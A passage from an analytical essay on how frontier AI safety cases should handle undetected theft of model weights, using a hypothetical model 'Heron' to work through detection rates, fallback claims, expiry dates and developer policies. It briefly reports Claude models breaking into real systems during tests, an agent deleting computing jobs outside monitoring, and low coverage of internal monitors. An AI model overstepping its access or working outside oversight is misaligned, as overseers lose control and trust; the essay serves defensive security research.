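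Chip controls matter more if the thief wants to use the model on a large scale, such as to search thousands of programs for flaws or speed up a whole country's AI research. A state with 100,000 H100s could run 6,250 copies of Heron at full size, while a state with 1,600 could run 100. Restricting sales can limit how many copies a state can run, but it doesn't remove chips the state already has, and a state that makes its own chips can replace some of those it can't buy.

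The November rule also formally ended a US export category for AI model weights, which the government had created in January 2025 as part of a set of rules it never enforced. That category could have given prosecutors another charge against someone who sent weights abroad, but it wouldn't have stopped a secret copy from leaving.

### Preparing for misuse from any source

Some defences work no matter which model, if any, helped the attacker. A software company that quickly fixes flaws in its products is safer from hackers, whether they use a stolen copy of Heron, a free model or no AI at all. Good disease surveillance, protective equipment and the ability to make vaccines quickly help against both engineered and natural viruses.

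Google DeepMind lists "societal readiness" among its measures against misuse. It aims to prevent severe harm even if bad actors get access to a dangerous capability, for example by using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) call for similar investment to prepare for open-weight models, and the same reasoning applies to stolen models.

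Preparedness is useful even if there was no theft, because free models will probably match Heron within months and society will need the defences anyway. If there was a theft, society needs them sooner and won't have been warned.

But Heron's developer can't do most of this itself. Governments, hospitals and thousands of companies have to act, and a public health system takes years to build. It is also hard to prepare for every attack. A state can study its target's defences and plan around them, whereas a criminal group is more likely to use whatever the model suggests and fail if the target is ready.

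### Warning the people who can close the gaps

A developer that discovers a theft can give much more specific warnings. If it knows Heron is good at finding flaws in a certain kind of software, it can warn that software's maintainers. For biological threats, it could warn the companies that make DNA to order. Many of them screen orders for dangerous sequences, and for a while they could check unusual orders and new customers more strictly.

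Sending a warning takes a few days at most, but fixing the problem can take much longer. The cryptographic weaknesses from December are a useful comparison, though they didn't involve theft. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government before they told the public, and they are withholding their methods. They are also moving their own systems to safer cryptography, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with critical systems done earlier. So two of the richest AI companies, with full knowledge of the problem, may still need more than six months after the announcement to fix it.

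A thief who stole a new model might be ahead of the best free models for only two to ten months. If repairs take six months, they could arrive after most of that advantage has gone. A warning is still worth sending, because some defenders can move faster and the most important systems can be repaired first. But warnings work best for software, where one maintainer can fix a flaw for millions of users. The human body has no equivalent patch, and a state with its own laboratories may not need to order DNA from anyone.

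Developers can also give defenders access to the model so that they can search for the same weaknesses as the thief, as the trusted users of Claude Mythos Preview did. Anthropic didn't need to know of a theft to give them access, and other developers could make early access routine. If Heron's developer gives defenders access before every release, they will fix some of the weaknesses even if a thief has had the weights since March.

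A developer can also tell software maintainers what to fix without having discovered a theft, because it learns what its model can do by testing it. It can act as though somebody else might already have a copy. Giving defenders early access to the model adds risk, since every extra organisation with access is another possible route for misuse, but the developer can let them use the model on its own servers without giving them the weights.

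### Courts, sanctions and threats

Legal action is slow and depends on knowing whom to accuse. US prosecutors took about two years to convict Linwei Ding after Google found his earlier uploads, even though they could bring him to trial and Google had detailed logs. By the time of the verdict, free models would probably have overtaken any model stolen at the start of those two years.

A court can act faster against a copy that is offered publicly, for example by ordering a website to remove it. Removal is worthwhile even if it misses some copies, because it keeps the model away from people who wouldn't know where else to look. A court can't do anything about a private copy that nobody has found. Even when the model is public, legal terms can be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence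 explicitly prohibited.

Sanctions can reach people outside a court's power by freezing their assets or banning others from trading with them. MLex reported that Ding's company has come under sanctions. Sanctions can hurt a business that wants foreign customers, but a ransomware gang that already hides its identity has less to lose. The damage to a state depends on how much it trades with the countries imposing the sanctions and whether those countries are willing to accept the harm to themselves.

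Prosecution and sanctions don't recover stolen weights. Their main value is that they might deter future thieves, but only if those thieves expect to be caught. Suppose a state thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer will notice a theft, and then a 50% chance that the US will identify the thief and respond. The overall chance of punishment is 5%, so the punishment would have to be more than 20 times the gain for the expected loss to exceed it. If the developer raised its chance of detecting the theft to 50%, the punishment would only have to be more than four times the gain. Better detection therefore makes threats of punishment more credible, even if no theft is ever detected.

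The US has not publicly said how it would respond to a state that stole model weights, according to Gekker and colleagues. They propose a detailed and mostly secret policy for officials, along with a shorter public statement that leaves the exact response open. US agencies can usually work out who was behind a major cyberattack, but they find it harder to prove this in public, so the policy would have to cover cases where the accused state denies involvement. Announcing how valuable the weights are could also encourage more attempts to steal them.

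Several government departments would have to agree on such a policy, which could take many months. Once it exists, the government could impose sanctions fairly quickly after a confirmed theft, but it would have no reason to impose them if the theft went undetected.

The threat of retaliation can still affect what a state does with the copy. If the state used Heron to help with a biological attack, the victim could retaliate for the attack without learning that a stolen model was involved. Fear of retaliation also gives the state a reason to keep the copy away from terrorists, since investigators might trace their use of it back to the state. It does much less to deter spying or secret research, where the state may expect never to be identified, and little to restrain a terrorist group willing to accept retaliation.

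## What must a credible safety case say about theft it might miss?

Heron's safety case deals with theft in a single claim, that people can use the model only through the developer's interface. The developer can't prove this, and a theft of the weights would make it permanently false. A more credible case would estimate how likely it is that the developer has missed a theft, and how much harm would result.

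This puts a security argument inside a safety case. Engineers have historically kept the two apart, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which urges AI developers to borrow more from older safety-critical industries. Some of those industries' methods work badly for theft because a thief, unlike a worn engine part, tries to avoid detection.

### What a detection claim needs

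The claim "We would notice a theft" is too vague for a reviewer to check. The developer has to name the attackers and routes the claim covers, because alarms that catch a criminal on the customer servers may miss an engineer with a backup drive.

Anthropic's February risk report provides some of the detail a credible safety case needs. It sorts attacks on the company's weights into six categories, including supply chain attacks, physical attacks and break-ins to cloud infrastructure. It is also fairly specific about which attackers it excludes, including about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. But its appendix on weight security gives no detection rate for any category. Heron's developer should give a rate for each category, or admit that it doesn't have one. It should also define its terms, since "insiders" could mean only its own staff or also everyone at a hosting partner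 who can reach the machines.

A rate also has to reflect how much activity the alarms cover. Coverage can be low, as it is for some of Anthropic's internal monitoring, which is meant to catch misbehaving models rather than thieves. One monitor checks 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. ai.rud.is reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's raised risk rating all happened in the traffic checked at 0.2%. At that level of coverage, the monitor has only about a 2% chance of reading at least one of ten incriminating exchanges.

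The alarm also has to come early enough. If staff need time $t_a$ to recognise a theft and time $t_r$ to stop it, and the thief needs time $t_f$ to get a usable copy out, the developer must show that

$$t_a + t_r < t_f$$

Here $t_f$ should be the time needed to steal the smallest usable copy. With Heron's cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a full copy takes 100 days, but a copy compressed to 31 gigabytes takes about three. If staff review the traffic once a week, they will stop the full-size theft months before it finishes, but may find that the compressed copy has already gone. Late discovery is still useful because the developer then knows that its premise is false. But the developer should report the chance of stopping a theft separately from the chance of discovering one afterwards.

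### What thirty staged thefts can prove

The best evidence for a detection rate is a test in which hired attackers try to steal the weights, or a harmless file of the same size, and keep a record of everything they do. If Heron's developer stages 30 thefts and the alarms catch all 30, the alarms could still miss other thefts.

If the alarms miss a share $m$ of such thefts, the chance of catching 30 in a row is $(1-m)^{30}$. Setting this to 5% gives

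$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%$$

With any higher miss rate, a perfect score would happen less than one time in twenty. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the alarms miss no more than about 9.5% of thefts like these. More tests lower the limit, but slowly:

| Staged thefts, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
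| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single missed theft in 30 would raise the limit to about 15%.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Thirty repeats of one trick on one server mostly show that the developer can catch that trick. If the testers tried ten thefts on each of three routes, the limit for each route taken alone is 26%. The people watching the alarms also shouldn't know when a test is on, or the developer will measure how they perform when they expect a theft.

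The bigger limitation is that the 9.5% applies only to attackers like the testers. In the earlier example of 10,000 developers, criminals and clumsy insiders commit 400 thefts and skilled spies commit 100. If the testers resemble the first group, the developers miss at most 38 of those 400 thefts, but they still miss 90 of the 100 by spies. Of the 9,628 developers with no alarm, 128 have then lost their weights, or about 1.3%. Catching every theft by the first group would only lower this to about 0.9%. The developer therefore has to either hire testers as skilled as the spies or state that it is guessing how often it would miss theft by spies.

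In November, OpenAI announced in *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI* that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use OpenAI's own models to challenge its defences. The stated purpose is to find weaknesses and test fixes, which is worth doing but doesn't by itself give a detection rate. To measure that rate, the testers would have to stage complete thefts and compare their own records with the alarms. AI testers could make 299 attempts affordable, although attempts by one model are probably less varied than they look.

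The developer should test its searches of old records in the same way. After some Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic noticed the omission only while gathering material to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. If it had first planted fake incidents among its records, it might have learned sooner that the search was incomplete.

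### If the model can't do it, theft matters less

Good alarms can still miss a theft, so the developer also needs to look for a fallback claim, meaning a reason the risk stays acceptable even if someone has the weights. The simplest is that the model can't do the dangerous thing, even without safeguards.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out how to argue this for cyberattacks. The work came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which later became the AI Security Institute. The argument goes roughly like this:

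1. The developer lists the easiest ways in which the model could cause serious harm. Each combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
2. It chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into a practice system. It also has to show that these tasks are a good guide to real attacks.
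3. It runs the tests in several ways, for instance with the model working alone and with people using it.
4. It checks whether the model lifts an attacker to the next level of skill. In the example, the non-expert must not become as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice.

The developer starts with the easiest attacks because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. If the tests are good and nobody gets much help from the model, a thief shouldn't get much help from a stolen copy either.

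One branch of the template does depend on who is running the model. Nobody can write a test for a kind of cyberattack that doesn't exist yet, so the developer supports its claim about new kinds of attack with monitoring after release, a plan to revise the safety case and evidence that it can respond. If the model is stolen, the developer can still look for unusual attacks, but it can't monitor what the thief does with the copy or switch it off. Feakins and colleagues make a different criticism of this branch, that it attaches evidence to a claim without an argument connecting them.

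Goemans and colleagues suggest that the safety case for an open-source model may need more foresight and a more future-proof account of the risks, because nobody can take such a model offline. A fallback against theft should meet the same standard.

The safety case should also allow for improvements to a stolen model. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case with a buffer for a year of better prompting and supporting software, plus further training that uses over 10% of the original computing. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new case. Heron's developer would know when its own staff had exceeded the buffer but not when a thief had, so it would have to estimate the thief's progress from what people achieve with comparable open-weight models.

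Heron's developer can't argue that a stolen copy would be too weak to matter, because its own tests found that the model could give a novice serious help. The argument also fails for some real models, including OpenAI's Astra. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction.

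Evidence that a model is below a capability threshold can also run out before the model reaches it. Anthropic's August risk report covers a stronger system called Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The concern there was automated AI research, but a test that every new model passes can't support a claim that a model lacks any dangerous capability.

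### Three weaker fallbacks

The developer might instead claim that the weights themselves resist misuse. To support this, it would give a red team the actual weights, as much money and computing as a serious thief would have, and any textbooks the model lacks. If the team still couldn't get dangerous help out of the model, the claim would be fairly strong. For biology, filtering the training data comes closest to providing this resistance, while safeguards added after training, the only kind Heron has, can be removed quickly.

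A developer could also claim that the model adds little to what is publicly available. It would test this by comparing the model with the best downloadable one on the dangerous task, using the same testers and no filters on either. Anthropic's risk reports estimate "marginal" risk, which is what the company's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, including closed models that those developers also protect with filters. A thief with unfiltered weights may gain far more than that comparison suggests, so the baseline for theft should be what the thief could have downloaded anyway.

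Anthropic also reports "absolute" risk, the level there would be across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. Reporting both is useful because small additions can add up to a large total. If five companies each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully claim to have added little risk.

The last claim is that society can absorb the misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* lists this as an alternative to relying on safeguards, and gives the example of hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. A developer could support the claim with evidence about the defenders, such as how quickly power grid operators install security patches. Any such claim needs a date. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a period when AI gives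 defenders an advantage that may be brief. If that's right, a claim that holds this winter may fail next year. The claim is harder to make for biological attacks, because defences against them take years to build.

The four fallbacks look like this for Heron and for a stronger successor:

| Fallback claim | Holds for Heron? | What happens with a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| It can't do the dangerous thing | No | Fails once the model crosses the threshold, and the tests may become uninformative first |
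| Its weights resist misuse | No | Gets harder, since a stronger model can work out more of what the developer removed |
| It adds little to what is public | Not yet | Fails for any model well ahead of the downloadable ones, at least for some months |
| Society can absorb the misuse | Doubtful for biology | Fails if attackers improve faster than defences |

All four tend to weaken as models improve, and they are weakest for a new model with abilities that no other developer's model has. That is the model a spy would most like to steal, and its safety case depends almost entirely on the premise that its weights are secure.

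The highest tolerable probability of theft, $q^*$, falls as a stolen copy becomes more dangerous. With the earlier numbers, a stolen copy of Heron would add 300 in 100,000 to the yearly risk of catastrophe, and $q^*$ was 2%. If a stolen Heron 2 would add ten times as much and nothing else changed, $q^*$ would be 0.2%. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 5%. For the developer to stay below $q^*$ for one year, the alarms would have to catch about 61% of thefts for Heron and about 96% for Heron 2. The developer could demonstrate the 61% rate by catching all of seven staged thefts. Demonstrating the 96% rate would take 78, all caught, and the testers would have to be as skilled as the real thieves.

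### How to keep doubt in the case

Goemans and colleagues' template includes defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine a claim. Listing them shows a reviewer where the argument could fail. A developer can address and remove most defeaters, such as "the testers didn't try hard enough". But "someone already has a copy of the weights" should stay listed for as long as the developer relies on the safety case, with a current estimate of its probability, because a year without signs of theft doesn't rule it out.

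The developer can also watch for signs that its claims are failing. A dynamic safety case links claims to measurements from the running system, so that the developer revises the argument when the measurements change. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, similarly uses safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If a company claims its cars rarely pass too close to cyclists, it counts how often they do. Too many close passes show the claim is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

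For Heron, useful indicators might be:

| Indicator | What should worry the developer |
|---|---|
| Share of surprise staged thefts that staff catch in time | A falling share, or any miss on a route it had called covered |
| Times someone opened the weights without an approved reason | Any |
| Machines that hold the weights but sit outside the egress limit | Any |
| Hours of access or traffic records that are missing | Any that nobody can explain |
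| Time that partners take to report a test intrusion | Longer than a theft would take |

These measurements would all be worth having, because they test whether the developer's security and detection measures work as claimed, and a bad result is a good reason to doubt Claim 1. But every result could be perfect while a thief runs Heron in another country, because the measurements cover only the developer's machines.

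Cars are different because their failures usually leave something to count, such as a near miss or a dent. Some failures inside an AI company do too. ai.rud.is describes an AI agent at Anthropic that deleted many computing jobs while working outside the company's monitoring. Staff found out because the jobs were gone, but they might never have known if the agent had only copied something.

In the AI Security Institute's approach to jailbreaks, a developer keeps estimating the risk while the model is in use, for instance from a bounty programme that pays people to report jailbreaks, and tightens its safeguards when the estimate gets too high. This approach has the same limit when applied to theft, because a spy has no reason to report one.

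### An expiry date and a condition for withdrawal

Since good readings can't clear an old theft, the developer needs a date after which it stops relying on the argument. It can calculate one. If the chance of a hidden theft grows by $r$ each year and the limit is $q^*$, the case lasts for

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-q^*)}{\ln(1-r)}$$

years. With a limit of 2% and the 1.3% a year from the example with staged thefts, that is about 18 months. The clock starts when the developer first stores the weights. If Heron spent six months in testing before its release, only a year is left on the day customers get access.

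At the end of that year, the developer can't just sign the same document again. It needs new evidence about the earlier years, such as another search of the old logs, or it has to reduce risk elsewhere. If the chance of a hidden theft has reached 2.6%, a possible stolen copy adds about 8 in 100,000 to the yearly risk. The ceiling is 10 in 100,000, so the risk from customers can be at most 2 in 100,000 instead of 4, and the developer would have to narrow access or strengthen the filters. It could also securely delete weights it no longer uses, which at least prevents new thefts of those weights.

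The developer should write down the condition for withdrawal before anyone needs it. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching a revision protocol, a policy document that sets out how the developer will update the case when circumstances change. For Heron, the protocol would contain the 2% limit for suspension and the rule for withdrawal. An executive who wants a 5% limit would then have to argue for it before a launch is at stake.

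A safety case that covers all this could still become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", merely confirming what the company already wanted to do. They stress that in older industries the case accompanies a system from early development until retirement. For theft, that would mean considering stolen weights before training begins, when the developer can still filter the data or decide to train a less dangerous model.

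### Heron's case before and after

With these repairs, and the same invented numbers, Heron's safety case might change as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim 1: access** | People can use Heron only through the developer's interface | After a year without an alarm, the chance that someone else holds a usable copy is about 1.3%, mostly because of spies |
| **Evidence for Claim 1** | A list of controls and no known incidents | Thirty varied staged thefts on each main route, all caught in time; separate figures from hosting partners; a stated guess for spies |
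| **Claim 2: filters** | Every request and answer passes through filters | The same, for customers only |
| **Claim 3: red team** | Testers needed longer to beat the filters than a novice would spend | The same, including testers who first practised on the weights in private |
| **Claim 4: response** | The developer will fix a jailbreak, or restrict access, before much harm results | The same for customers; for theft, staff can cut the connection before the smallest usable copy gets out |
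| **Fallback** | None | None yet; the developer compares Heron's virology with the best downloadable model every three months |
| **Standing defeater** | None | Someone may already have a copy |
| **Expiry** | None | 18 months after the developer first stored the weights |
| **Suspension and withdrawal** | None | Suspend above a 2% chance of theft; withdraw if someone confirms a copy |
| **Claim 5: conclusion** | Heron, served this way, stays below the risk threshold | Customers add 4 in 100,000 a year and a possible stolen copy adds another 4, against a ceiling of 10 |

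The repaired case isn't much stronger than the original, but it gives the reviewer assumptions to dispute, which the original did not. It passes with 8 in 100,000, and only if the reviewer accepts the 5% chance of theft, the one-in-five share for spies and the harm from a stolen copy. If the chance of theft is really 10%, the probability of a hidden theft after one quiet year is about 2.8%, and the case fails.

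### What developers do now

Developers have published parts of such a case, but no public document comes close to a complete one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies. Eleven covered weight security, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. The halting conditions apply when a model becomes dangerous before the company has suitable protections. A missed theft doesn't change any test result, so it wouldn't trigger them. None of the nine elements METR looked for is a plan for responding to a successful theft.

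OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development for capabilities at the Critical level, whether or not the company intends to release the model. This requirement fits the problem well because a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist.

Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. This is frequent enough to catch many changes, but the claims in a report don't expire, so the company can repeat last year's claim about its weights without new evidence. Its scaling policy also contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It treats the security goals in its roadmap as public targets to grade itself against, not as hard commitments.

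OpenAI is at an earlier stage with safety cases. In September, it called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be a challenge. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for each stage from research to release. Each would be a natural point to ask whether someone might already have the weights.

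Outside assessors can help because they see what the public can't. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

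METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a non-public document with some of Anthropic's evidence, and on a version of the February risk report that included five passages missing from the public one. A similar review of weight security could examine the redacted caveats on Anthropic's controls and tell the public whether they undermine the company's claims, without revealing the caveats to potential thieves.

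Limits on publication are reasonable for details that would help an attacker, but they become a problem if an assessor finds signs of a theft that the company would like to play down. In that case, the assessor should be able to report directly to the person who can suspend the safety case, or to a government contact, without waiting for permission to publish. Assessors can't detect a stolen copy any better than the developer can, but they have less motive to believe that everything is fine.

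Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights", according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company is moving more than 100 technical staff to other work, including alignment. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted the delay.

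The timing is right, because thieves can't steal weights that don't exist yet. To judge whether six weeks is enough, an outsider would need to know which attackers Anthropic could stop in January but not in November, and how it had tested this. The delay also does nothing about older models that someone may already have stolen, and an intruder still in the network in January could reach the new weights.

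### Should a developer go ahead at all?

Some people would plan as if a thief will eventually get the weights of every important model. Such a plan doesn't depend on a premise that can become false without anyone noticing. It also encourages useful habits, like giving defenders early access and keeping logs for years. As a rule for approving models, though, it is extremely strict, because it would allow only models with a working fallback. If someone certainly has a copy of Heron, the yearly risk is 304 in 100,000, about thirty times the ceiling. The rule could also lead a company to neglect security because it expects the weights to be stolen anyway.

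Anthropic's approach is closer to accepting a stated residual risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers can make the risks very small but never zero. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Other industries accept small risks of disaster too, and outsiders can object to an honest number. But a security claim that excludes spies leaves part of the residual risk unstated. That part needs a number too, even a rough one, because it may be most of the total. The people who would suffer from a biological attack also never agreed to the risk ceiling.

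The strictest position is that nobody should build a model whose safety case has no fallback. This rightly requires the decision to be made before there are any weights to steal. The main objection is that fallbacks weaken as models improve, so the rule would in effect limit how capable AI can become. A company that followed it alone would probably fall behind competitors with worse security. It is also hard to predict before training exactly what a model will be able to do, although a developer can test during training and stop. Amodei supports a weaker version, in which governments would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

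The three positions disagree most about models like Heron. If a stolen copy of a model would add so little risk that $q^*$ is above 100%, the model has a fallback, and all three positions allow it. Heron's limit is 2%, so it passes only for someone who accepts a stated residual risk and believes the developer's numbers.

The three positions mostly agree again on Heron 2, which has a limit of 0.2%. To meet that limit, the alarms would have to catch about four in five spies even if they caught every criminal, and no developer has published evidence that it can do that. Someone who holds the residual-risk position would therefore also refuse to train Heron 2 until its developer had much better security or a working fallback.
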